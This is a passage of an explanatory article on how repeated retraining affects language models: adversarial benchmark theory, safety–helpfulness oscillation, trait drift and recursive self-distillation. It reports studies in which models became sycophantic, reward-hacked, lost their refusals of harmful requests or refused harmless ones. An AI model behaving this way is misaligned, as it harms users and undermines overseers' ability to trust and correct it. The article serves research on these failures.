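Further rounds may not help if all the models get the same small core of examples wrong. Suppose that a = 5%, that each model is wrong on 2.5% of ordinary examples, and that the core makes up 2.5% of those mistakes, or about 0.06% of all examples. Annotators add the core to the benchmark, but it is only 2.5% of the batch. The next model can learn everything else in the batch, still miss the core, and stay within its 5% error allowance. It also makes new mistakes elsewhere, which fill most of the next batch. The core therefore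 never becomes large enough for training to have to fix it, and votes among the models don't correct it because every model gets it wrong.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the error stays at or above a²/8 no matter how many rounds there are or how the developers weight the examples or the votes. At a = 5% that is 0.03%, far below the 2.75% that three rounds guarantee, so the error may well keep falling after the third round. But the theorem rules out a guarantee that more rounds will bring the error below the order of a².

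Wrong labels make this worse. Suppose 5% of examples are labeled by coin flip. Even the best model gets half of these wrong, or 2.5% of all examples. If it also makes real mistakes on another 1%, about 70% of the failures that annotators collect have random labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that when the share of random labels exceeds a, such examples can make up a substantial part of the benchmark for many rounds. The model then spends much of its training on examples it can't learn anything from.

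### A hierarchy of votes

Shirali and colleagues also analyse a more elaborate design. The developers run the three-round procedure and take the vote. Annotators then collect examples the vote gets wrong, and the developers add these to the starting data and run all three rounds again. After a third run, the results of the three runs are combined by another vote to give the final answer.

This lowers the guaranteed error from the order of a² to the order of a³. The guarantee can't be improved to the order of a⁴, even though the second layer repeats a step that turned a into a², because there is a case in which the error is at least a³/2.

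This takes nine rounds of annotation instead of three, and a third layer would take 27. The runs also have to be done one after another, because annotators working on separate runs at the same time might find the same weaknesses.

### What happens over many rounds

Shirali and colleagues simulated the simple design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only examples that a first network had classified correctly, so zero error was possible. They then repeatedly trained small networks, giving more weight to the examples each one got wrong. In 100 runs on the images and 50 on the sentences, the vote's error levelled off above zero. Runs whose early models shared a set of mistakes, as in the proof, tended to end with higher error (the correlation was 0.46 on one dataset and 0.68 on the other). The simulations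 had no human annotators, who might have invented new examples.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers write statements about ten short passages over 20 rounds. The workers tried to fool RoBERTa, a language model that judged whether each statement followed from its passage. After every round the team retrained the model on all the data so far. For comparison, other workers wrote statements without seeing any model. These ordinary statements produced the more accurate model for the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on adversarial statements made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements, on a test that experts had written separately. Workers found the adversarially trained model harder to fool over time, and the team stopped when the model's accuracy began to level off.

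This is consistent with the theory, in which each round collects all of a model's failures. Each round here collected 550 statements, so 20 real rounds may correspond to only a few theoretical ones. Still, a developer who judged the method after three or four rounds would have abandoned it too early.

More recent systems use models in place of human annotators. In *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes examples, and the system keeps only those that the current classifier gets wrong and whose labels all three judge models agree with. Retraining on a mixture of these and the original data raised a small RoBERTa model's accuracy from 75.0% to 81.0% on ANLI, a test that people wrote to fool such models.

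Without a good check on the labels, repeated retraining can make a model worse. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied R-Zero, a system in which one copy of a model writes maths questions and another solves them. The writer earns the highest reward when about half of the solver's attempts agree, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. The solver's average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 46.2% to a peak of 49.1% in round three, then fell to 34.6% after round ten.

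The cause resembles the problem of random labels. Questions that divide the solver's answers earn a higher reward, whether they are difficult or just missing a condition. In samples of 200 questions per round, the share of valid ones fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Li and colleagues then trained the same base model on two versions of one dataset, identical except that a stronger model had repaired the invalid questions in one of them. The model trained on the repaired version averaged 49.9%, compared with 46.5% for the one trained on the original.

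Their own system discards questions that look invalid, and it gives the question writer no reward for a question of the same type as any of eight others drawn from the same batch. The solver reached its highest average, 51.9%, in round ten. At the start, a stronger model had to label the examples that taught the solver to recognise invalid questions. R-Zero's peak in round three fits the theorem about label noise better than the three-round theorem. It does not confirm the latter, which concerns votes among classifiers with correct labels. *AERO* (2026) found a similar decline in another self-training system, where the majority answer was right only 35% of the time by the fifth round.

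### Which assumptions fail for language models

The convergence theorem requires a loss with a single minimum and enough curvature around it. Many different settings of a large language model's weights fit the same data about equally well, and the one fine-tuning reaches depends on where it started. Farina and Perdomo point out that even for simple linear models, the two most common losses lack the required curvature unless the developer adds a penalty.

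The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. But users remember earlier versions, and events outside the developer's control change what they ask. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to data that change for both reasons. The target of retraining then changes over time, and there may be no fixed model for it to settle on.

A developer also has no practical way to calculate εβ/γ for billions of weights. Measuring behaviour is easier. Moritz Hardt shows that in a linear case like the answer-length example, three successive models are enough to work out the strength of the influence. If the average length goes from 400 to 300 to 250 words, the second change is half the first, so the influence is 0.5. This works only if users react the same way in each round, and noise can easily distort the ratio once the changes become small.

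The theory of dynamic benchmarks assumes that every example has one right label and that the developer can take a majority vote among the models. But many requests to a chatbot have several good answers, and three different essays have no obvious majority. Developers also usually deploy a single model. The three-round guarantee applies only to the vote, so the latest model on its own may be wrong more often than the first.

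## When correcting one score worsens another

A developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may find at the next evaluation that it has become less helpful with harmless ones. If the next round of training corrects this, the model may start answering dangerous requests again. This cycle can continue for as long as the developer corrects whichever score looks worse.

### Two targets and one adjustment

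Suppose the developer in the refusal example adds a second test, made up of harmful requests that the model should refuse. The model refuses 10% of harmless requests and answers 10% of harmful ones, and the developer wants to reduce both figures to 5%. We assume that training changes only the model's general readiness to refuse, shifting the log-odds of a refusal by the same amount on every prompt.

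Cutting needless refusals from 10% to 5% changes their odds from 1:9 to 1:19. The same retraining multiplies the odds of answering a harmful request by 19/9, which raises the rate of harmful answers from 10% to 19%. In the next round, the developer cuts harmful answers to 5%, and needless refusals rise to 19%. The model then alternates between these two states indefinitely.

Each correction here hits its target exactly, and the scores arrive on time and contain no noise. So the cycle has a different cause from the swings that large gains and late scores produce. Smaller corrections could keep the model near 10% on both tests, but no sequence of them can reach 5% on both unless the model also gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

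### Trade-offs and forgetting

In a real trade-off, every model the developer could train that does better on one score does worse on the other. With forgetting, the developer could train a model that does well on both, but training for one behaviour has overwritten weights that the other relied on. The developer can't tell these cases apart from a single pair of scores. Protecting the old behaviour during training can reduce forgetting, but in a real trade-off the developer can only choose a compromise.

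*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats part of the damage from safety training as forgetting. Its method uses a little general data to find the directions in which changing the weights would affect abilities such as reasoning and truthfulness, then removes those directions from each safety update. If an update would move one weight by 3 and another by 4, and general ability depended only on the first, the method would move only the second.

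When Sun and colleagues applied SFT and then DPO, protecting general ability raised the average improvement over ten tests of safety and general ability from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama3.1-8B. If the whole loss of general ability had been a real trade-off, protecting it should have reduced safety by a similar amount. But the protection holds only for small steps, and Sun and colleagues do not attribute all of the loss to forgetting.

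A trade-off may also depend on which answers the model has learned to give. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the company used to rely mainly on training ChatGPT either to comply with a prompt or to refuse it. For GPT-5, it rewarded the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, such as a general answer to a virology question when a detailed one could help an attacker. OpenAI reports that this made the model safer and more helpful, with fewer needless refusals. In the example above, partial answers would give the developer a second thing to adjust.

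### A price on unsafe answers

Constrained training handles both scores in one procedure. The developer maximises one of them, usually helpfulness, and sets a limit on the other, such as unsafe answers to at most 5% of risky prompts. Training then rewards

helpfulness − λ × safety cost,

where the multiplier λ determines how much an unsafe answer counts against the model. After each measurement, λ rises if the model is over the limit and falls if it is under:

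new λ = old λ + step × (measured cost − limit), but never below 0.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for breaking the limit. If λ adjusts too slowly, the model keeps breaking the limit, and if λ adjusts too strongly, the model becomes overly cautious.

The price lags behind the model because it adds up past violations. Suppose that at λ = 1 the penalty exactly cancels the pull towards helpfulness, so training leaves the share of unsafe answers where it is. Each 0.1 above 1 lowers that share by one percentage point per round, and each 0.1 below 1 raises it by one. After every test, the developer changes λ by 0.1 for each point above or below the 5% limit. A model that starts at 9%, with λ at 1, goes through these rounds:

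| Round | Unsafe answers at the test | λ used in training | Unsafe answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.4 | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.4 | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 1.0 | 1% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.6 | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.6 | 9% |
| 6 | 9% | 1.0 | 9% |

In round 2 the model is exactly at the limit, but λ is still 1.4 because of the earlier violation, so training pushes the share down to 1%. λ then falls until the share can rise again, but by then it is low enough that the share goes past the limit. After round 6 both are back at their starting values, and the cycle repeats. Helpfulness would swing the opposite way.

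Changing λ in smaller steps does not stop the cycle. With steps a fifth as large, each cycle takes about 14 rounds instead of six, and the share of unsafe answers still swings about four points above and below the limit.

The average over the six rounds is exactly 5%, but that does not help people who use the 9% version. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) raises the same problem with the theory of these methods, since standard guarantees concern the average over all training steps but developers deploy the last model. In the simplest problems of this kind, when the model and the multiplier both update from each other's old values, the swings grow at every step. With the numbers above, they would grow by a factor of about 1.4 per round until the share of unsafe answers reached zero.

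Their remedy is to act on a prediction of the next violation, calculated as twice the latest violation minus the one before. In the example, the first round is unchanged. By the second test the model has gone from four points over the limit to the limit itself, so the prediction is four points under. That takes λ straight back to 1, and the model stays at 5%.

It works this neatly only because of the numbers chosen. The rule still settles if the model responds more weakly than assumed, or less than a third more strongly, but the swings grow if the response is stronger than that. The prediction also amplifies noise. If two tests have independent errors of the same typical size, the error in the predicted violation is about 2.2 times as large as the error in a single test.

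### Multipliers in language-model training

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes an early use of multipliers in RLHF that had a different purpose. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) looked for the reward-model score beyond which higher scores no longer meant better answers, and made that score a limit. They used a smooth function to keep the multipliers between −1 and 1. The 2025 paper argues that this function made the multipliers change more slowly, so they stayed high for too long after the model had met the limit. It replaces the function with a simple cutoff at −1 and 1.

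Swings like those in the table occur in practice. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that the safety cost rose and fell in waves while a language model was being trained to write prompts that provoke unsafe answers, and that the multiplier moved slightly later than the cost. *RedRFT* (2025) covers the same kind of training and warns that a badly chosen step size for the multiplier causes severe oscillation.

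A short run may show only part of a cycle. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier rose while the model's cost was above the limit and fell once the cost was below it, in a run of 20 training steps. Looser limits made the model more helpful but less harmless, so a developer using the multiplier still had to choose a compromise between the two.

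Li, Ju and Shroff tested their predictive rule on a 7-billion-weight Alpaca model, with about 27,000 training prompts. They deliberately used steps large enough to make the standard method unstable. The predictive version ended within the safety limit and kept a competitive helpfulness score, while the standard version became less safe. This shows that prediction helps when the steps are too large, but not that it beats a standard method with well-chosen steps. Reward and cost models also did the final scoring, so the result is weak evidence of how people would judge the answers.

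Prediction is closely related to an older remedy, PID control, which is a standard method in engineering. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) with applying it to the multiplier. An ordinary multiplier responds only to the sum of past violations. PID control adds one term for the current violation and another for how fast it is changing. Summing the predictive rule's corrections also gives a term for the current violation, so the two methods damp the cycle in much the same way.

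*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost of a batch of answers is above the limit. Past violations don't build up, so this source of lag disappears, but the developer has to choose the size of the penalty in advance.

All these methods adjust the penalty during a training run, often at every step. A developer who changes the mix of safety and helpfulness data after each evaluation does something similar by hand, but far less often and with less idea of how the model will respond.

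### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

The examples so far assume that training for helpfulness undoes training for safety as easily as the reverse. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tests this assumption on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model acts as an agent with simulated tools such as email and medical records. A second model simulates what the tools return, and a third scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

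Most of the requests are legitimate but risky to carry out without checking. One is to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but it doesn't include the new dose. Before Plaut's training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and entered it in the record, which scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked for the dose instead, which scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

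Before this training, the four open models in Plaut's experiment (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4) tended to act at the first opportunity, without finding out what they needed to know. Plaut had expected them to start out safe and become less so under helpfulness training. Since they didn't start out safe, Plaut trained them first for safety and then for helpfulness. Plaut trained other copies in the reverse order, for only one of the two goals, or on the average of both scores.

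Plaut used DPO on pairs of attempts at the same task, where one attempt scored at least two points higher than the other. Plaut trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half, repeating this with three random splits. Two models served as graders, and each trained model was always tested with the grader that had not scored its training data. This made it less likely that a model would do well just by learning one grader's quirks.

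To measure how much of the safety training survived, Plaut defines persistence as

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone),

where "both stages" means safety first and helpfulness second. A value of 1 means that the helpfulness stage did no damage to safety, and 0 means that it wiped out the earlier training. For example, if helpfulness training alone gives a safety score of 1.0, safety training alone gives 2.5 and the two in sequence give 2.26, the persistence is 1.26/1.5, or 0.84. Helpfulness persistence uses the same formula with the two kinds of training exchanged.

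Plaut ran every experiment at two strengths of regularisation. Average safety persistence was 0.84 at both, meaning that 84% of the safety improvement remained, measured against models trained only for helpfulness. Safety persistence in individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. Average helpfulness persistence was only 0.11 at the weaker regularisation and 0.04 at the stronger, and both 95% intervals included zero.

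In this experiment, models trained in either order ended up closer to the safe end. On a simple see-saw, the last stage of training would have decided where they ended up, and both kinds of persistence would have been near 0. The penalty for moving away from the previous model does not explain the difference, because it was the same at every stage and the first round of safety training still moved the models a long way.

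The choice of training pairs may explain some of it. An agent that spots missing information and offers the user clear options typically scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, while one that goes ahead unsafely scores 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. The safety gap of at least two points is large enough for the safety data to include pairs that favour asking, but the one-point helpfulness gap is too small to qualify, so training on the helpfulness data would rarely push a cautious agent to take the risk. Plaut suggests more generally that a model trained for safety may already be close to a local optimum for helpfulness, but has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

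The two scores still moved in opposite directions. Across all the models and training orders, a straight line with a negative slope accounted for 77% of the variation in how much the scores changed. The result of training on both scores at once fell on the same line. The tasks do allow a model to be both safe and helpful, since GPT-5.1, whose attempts were part of the training data, averaged 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety with one of the graders. The smaller models may have been unable to find strategies that achieve both, or they may have had too little data. The combined training used between 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, compared with more than 10,000 for either score alone.

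Earlier studies of chat models found that further fine-tuning easily weakens safety training, sometimes even when the data are harmless. Those studies mostly measured refusals of harmful requests, so Plaut's result adds a different case and does not contradict them. Plaut's result also covers only two stages, with no correction based on the second stage's scores. Over more rounds, a developer could still cause the scores to cycle, but would have to train much harder in one direction than in the other.

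### OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's tone

In April 2025, OpenAI tried to make better use of feedback in a GPT-4o update by adding a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The user trial before launch also measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was poorly suited to catching a fault that users tended to reward. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

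OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. Restoring the old version also removed any side effects of the update that nobody had noticed.

OpenAI rolled back another update in June. Its *Model Release Notes* say the update, deployed less than a week earlier, was meant to improve the length of o4-mini's answers. This time the company was already measuring the behaviour that got worse, and its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

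OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, on examples that would normally lead to excessive agreement. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI acknowledged that such reductions can make users less satisfied. About a week after the release, it made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" following complaints that the model felt too formal. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) quotes the company as saying that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

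OpenAI also restored access to GPT-4o after some subscribers said that they preferred its warmth. OpenAI later wrote that this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), published in November, describes the new model as "warmer". In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and in February it made the model's tone "more measured and grounded". In March it reduced unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant, and later that month it cut back on teasing phrases that invite the user to keep talking. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* quotes a promise to address "overly cautious or preachy responses".

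Read in order, these announcements suggest a model that became too agreeable, then too formal, then warmer, then more restrained. They show that user feedback influenced training and that OpenAI responded to complaints about one version by changing a later one, but they do not establish that the model's behaviour oscillated, because the release notes describe the 2026 changes without giving scores and warmth is not the same as sycophancy. If OpenAI's internal tests were right, the company made GPT-5 warmer without making it more sycophantic, which could not happen if the model were simply swinging between two extremes.

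The versions also differed in more than tone. GPT-5 was a new model, while OpenAI made the January change through the system prompt, without changing the weights. The users who complained about formality may not have been the ones who complained about flattery, so complaints about formality could have appeared even if OpenAI had found a good compromise. Retesting the saved versions for warmth and sycophancy with the same system prompt could distinguish between these explanations.

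## Drift across rounds

A developer can hold a model's refusal rate at 5% for a year while the model's other behaviours drift. Each round of fine-tuning changes weights that many behaviours share. If the refusal rate changes, the next evaluation shows it and the developer corrects it, but changes in behaviours that no test measures go uncorrected.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analyses drift mathematically in a very small network. The simplest such network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, so only the product of the weights affects the output. If the right product is 6, the weights can be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6. Noise in training moves both weights. Training keeps pulling their product back to 6, which limits the error, but it doesn't restore the original pair, so the weights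 drift among pairs that work equally well. The same drift can change a language model's behaviour, because two sets of weights with the same score on 400 refusal prompts may produce different answers to other requests.

Fine-tuning can shift a trait even when the data has no obvious connection to it. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports on copies of three models fine-tuned to show no particular trait. In one, Qwen3.5-9B, traits shifted about half as far as they typically did when training targeted a different trait. Across all three models, these shifts had a correlation of 0.46 with the average side effects of targeted training. Each model therefore seems prone to drift in certain directions, though the correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a less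 consistent pattern. During fine-tuning on data that favoured no animal, models' preferences for particular animals rose, fell, or jumped and then returned.

Some side effects depend on documents the model was trained on much earlier. According to *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), training on documents can link two behaviours, so that later fine-tuning on one also brings out the other.

A test can also miss a change in the behaviour it measures. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compared a model fine-tuned on 75% harmful examples with one fine-tuned on no harmful examples. Their self-interest scores were within 3 points when the models reasoned before answering, but with reasoning turned off, the model trained on harmful examples scored 30 points lower.

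### Random changes, steady pushes and amplification

Let u(t) be the distance, in percentage points, that an unmeasured behaviour has moved after t rounds. A simple equation covers the main kinds of drift:

u(t+1) = (1 + a)u(t) + b + noise.

The constant b pushes the behaviour in the same direction every round, and a is the effect of the behaviour's current level on its next change. If both are zero, only random changes accumulate. With one point of noise per round, the behaviour will typically be 5 points from where it started after 25 rounds. A steady push of half a point per round would move it 12.5 points in that time.

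The tendency amplifies itself if a is positive and decays if a is negative. If a is 0.1, a tendency that starts at 2 points grows to about 22 after 25 rounds. After only five rounds, the random walk, the steady push and the amplified tendency would be hard to tell apart, at about 2.2, 2.5 and 3.2 points.

Random changes can accumulate and become permanent when a model learns only from its predecessor's answers. Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain flattery, and each new model copies the share it finds in 100 answers from the last one. The expected share stays at 20%, but after 20 rounds the actual share will typically be about 17 points away from that. If a sample contains no flattery, the next model and all later ones produce none. Flattery eventually disappears with probability 80% and appears in every answer with probability 20%. *Lost in Retraining* (2025) analyses this process for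 a broad family of statistical models.

The side effects of corrections can cancel out instead of accumulating. Suppose each one-point cut in the refusal rate makes the model half a point more sycophantic, and each one-point increase reverses that. The total rise in sycophancy is then half the net drop in refusals, however many times the refusal rate has gone up and down. Drift continues only if the side effects don't cancel, for example because the developer uses the same flattering tone in the training examples that lower refusals and those that raise them.

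A correct reward can still amplify a trait that it does not mention. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this for reinforcement learning, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with success / average success.

Suppose 20% of answers are flattering, and that 60% of these are correct, compared with 47.5% of the others. If the developer trains only on correct answers, the share of flattering ones rises to 24%. If flattering answers keep the same advantage, their share reaches about 72% after ten rounds, even though the developer rewards only correctness. The paper compares this to the foxes that Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. He selected them only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

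### Training on the previous model's answers

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait grows when each model learns from the one before. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They gave models one of seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, or misalignment in the form of risky financial advice. They then trained successive models by one of three methods: SFT on chat answers, training on free-form documents, or DPO.

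GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 prompts for the trait and for coherence, each on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the trait score rose at least 15 points above the first trained model's score. This threshold excludes most of the noise between runs, but it would also exclude a slow drift of 10 points.

In the main chat and document experiments, every cycle started from the initial model, so only the generated data carried over. Of 270 document-training trials, 12 showed amplification: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, the trait grew when each model learned from 30 documents and held steady or decayed with 50.

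Chat training was just as sensitive. The lucky trait grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples and each later one on 30 or 40. When the first model had trained on 26, the trait fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

When Roe and colleagues repeated the chat runs that had shown amplification, using new random seeds, 43 of 170 repeats amplified again, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the first model, only 1 of 170 amplified. Part of this drop comes from how sharply the score depends on the number of initial examples. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples raised the score from about 5% to about 40%, and two more raised it past 80%. Because of this sensitivity, many of the retrained models never acquired the trait, so later cycles had nothing to amplify.

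Larger samples preserved traits better but did not strengthen them. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, bliss stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it lasted for at least 20 cycles. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) suggests a reason. In a chain of simple statistical learners with the same starting assumptions, each generation multiplies any deviation from those assumptions by m/(m + k), where m is the number of examples and k is the number of examples that would carry as much weight as the assumptions. If k is 10, a deviation shrinks to 18% of its original size after six generations with 30 examples each, but only to 94% with 1,000.

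### Preference training that continues from the last model

DPO gave a very different result. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, to imitate users who always prefer the newest version. They also continued training the latest model instead of restarting. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the lucky and bliss scores rose over successive cycles across a wide range of settings, sometimes to extreme levels. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose.

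The amplification mostly disappeared when every cycle restarted from the initial model. The one exception was the setup with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

But continuing from the last model was not enough by itself to cause amplification. A single model trained repeatedly on its own documents showed none, and in chat training for hopelessness, it made little difference whether training continued from the last model or restarted. DPO adds a contrast between the new answers and the old ones, which pushes the model further in the direction it has already moved. When Roe and colleagues took the rejected answers from the model two cycles back instead of the initial one, the lucky trait still grew.

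Amplification usually made the answers worse. In one chat run, the luckiest model wrote almost nothing but emojis, and some hopeless models kept apologising. Under DPO, coherence scores mostly stayed high, but sentences became very short. Roe and colleagues see this loss of coherence as a natural deterrent, but it is unreliable because some of their sycophantic models stayed superficially fluent while praising users for stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

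### Recursive self-distillation

In self-distillation, one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a prompt plus some extra text, while the student is given only the prompt. Training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's, so the student learns to answer as if it had been given the extra text too. In the recursive version, the updated student becomes the next teacher.

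Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, tried this with 20 harmful prompts that their original models all handled safely, using a fixed phrase such as "Excellent" as the extra text. They then measured how often the models complied with 440 other harmful requests. When the teacher wrote the training answers, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B. When the student wrote the answers, compliance rose to between 47% and 57%.

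The phrase "I like Owls" also had a large effect, while "Do not help with my request" did not make the models less safe. In another experiment, a simulated user gave encouraging feedback and accepted refusals, yet Qwen3's compliance rose to as much as 64%. After excluding models that produced too many broken answers, Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected the training epoch with the highest harm scores on a separate set of prompts for each setup, so the figures show how bad the problem can get rather than what happens at a typical stopping point.

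As controls, they also fine-tuned the original models directly on the same safe answers and repeated the distillation with a fixed teacher. Compliance did not rise in either case.

A small shift can become a large one if the teacher is repeatedly replaced by its latest student. Suppose the extra phrase raises the log-odds of complying by 0.1. A student with a fixed teacher copies that shift once, and its compliance rises from 26% to 28%. If each student instead becomes the next teacher, the phrase adds another 0.1 at each step, and compliance reaches 94% after 38 steps.

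This doesn't explain why the models became less safe rather than safer. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the phrases to the original models' prompts, compliance stayed the same or fell. They tentatively suggest that the phrases slightly change the probabilities of the first few words, where safety training has most of its effect, and that recursion magnifies the change. In one Qwen3 run, the trained model did differ from the original mostly in those first words.

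Scores on grade-school maths and instruction-following did not fall, so a developer who evaluated only those abilities would not have noticed that the model had lost most of its refusals. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, compliance increased more in larger models, rising by 64 percentage points in the largest.

Training on randomly generated harmless prompts alone did not cause the problem in preliminary tests. But when Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected harmless prompts whose updates favoured unsafe answers, Qwen3's compliance rose to 83%. Training can therefore cause the problem without harmful prompts, though the selection method used unsafe answers from an already misaligned model.

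### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers across different samples or wordings, usually by training it on its own outputs instead of human labels. One method keeps the answer the model is most confident in, and another has the model rewrite its own draft. Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods in 602 runs in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion weights to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 faulty models, and then applied consistency training in a single pass.

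Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, decreased in 63% of runs. Emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples, decreased in 72%, and sycophancy in only 25%. The method that matches a model's internal activations across prompts lowered reward hacking by 55 points on average but raised sycophancy by 19.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency preserves behaviours that are already uniform. Their sycophantic models mostly followed one template of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. A model that already agrees with everyone can become more consistent by agreeing more reliably. This effect may matter less for finished chatbots, since sycophancy rose by about 20 points in Llama base models but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions.

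Training on the model's own answers did not by itself increase sycophancy. When each model trained on its single most likely answer to each prompt, sycophancy fell by 0.7 points. It rose by 4.2 points when the model trained on its most confident answer out of three, and by 7.8 points when it trained on a rewritten draft. Africa and Mani attribute the increases to selection and scoring, but rewriting a draft does not require choosing among several answers, so selection cannot be the whole explanation.

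Harmful compliance on a separate test, StrongREJECT, rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. The starting score was so low that it could hardly have fallen, but the result still shows that a method can reduce one fault while increasing another that the developer was not trying to change.

### Why the results differ

The results conflict less than the titles suggest, because the training procedures differ. Roe and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to copy a set of answers, as do Abdel Sadek and colleagues' two controls, and none of these reliably made a trait grow. Their continual DPO and recursive self-distillation instead apply new training pressure to a model that earlier rounds have already changed.

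| Procedure | Where training starts each time | What the model learns | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat or document training (Roe and colleagues) | Initial model | To copy the last model's answers | Trait held or decayed |
| Continual DPO (Roe and colleagues) | Last model | To prefer the last model's answers to the initial model's | Trait often grew |
| DPO with restarts (Roe and colleagues) | Initial model | To prefer the last model's answers to the initial model's | Trait mostly held or decayed |
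| Recursive self-distillation (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Last model | To answer as it would with the extra phrase | Harmful compliance rose |
| Distillation from a fixed teacher (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Last model | To answer as the original would with the phrase | No rise |

If each round restarts from the same model, the effects of training can accumulate only through the data. A single pass of consistency training can show which behaviours the method reinforces, and those are the most likely to grow if a developer repeats it, but one pass can't show accumulation.

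The experiments also measured different things. Roe and colleagues started with an artificial trait and tested whether it would become stronger. Abdel Sadek and colleagues started with safe models and tested whether their refusals would persist. Both results can be true, because a trait can fail to grow even as a safeguard weakens.

### What carries over to evaluation-driven training

All of these models learned from their own outputs, and no evaluation score determined the next correction. The rate of 12 in 270 is therefore weak evidence of how often amplification would happen in an ordinary evaluate-and-retrain loop. In that loop, retraining on each new score also pushes the measured behaviour back towards its target, which did not happen in the experiments.

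The difference between copying and pushing should carry over. If a developer corrects the refusal rate towards 5%, the corrections become small once the rate settles, and so should most of their side effects. If the developer keeps rewarding whatever users like best, the push continues, and continued training can add each round's effect to the last. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a likely result. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that user feedback can push a model towards sycophancy, but a single update doesn't show that the effect accumulates. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance at the time but had not yet made that work part of its launch checks.

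Self-generated data can also improve safety. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a model that trains on its own judgements of how well its answers follow a written specification. The model's harmfulness score on AgentHarm, a test of AI agents, fell from 22.6 to 14.8, and its score on a test of agentic misalignment fell from 79.1 to 3.8.

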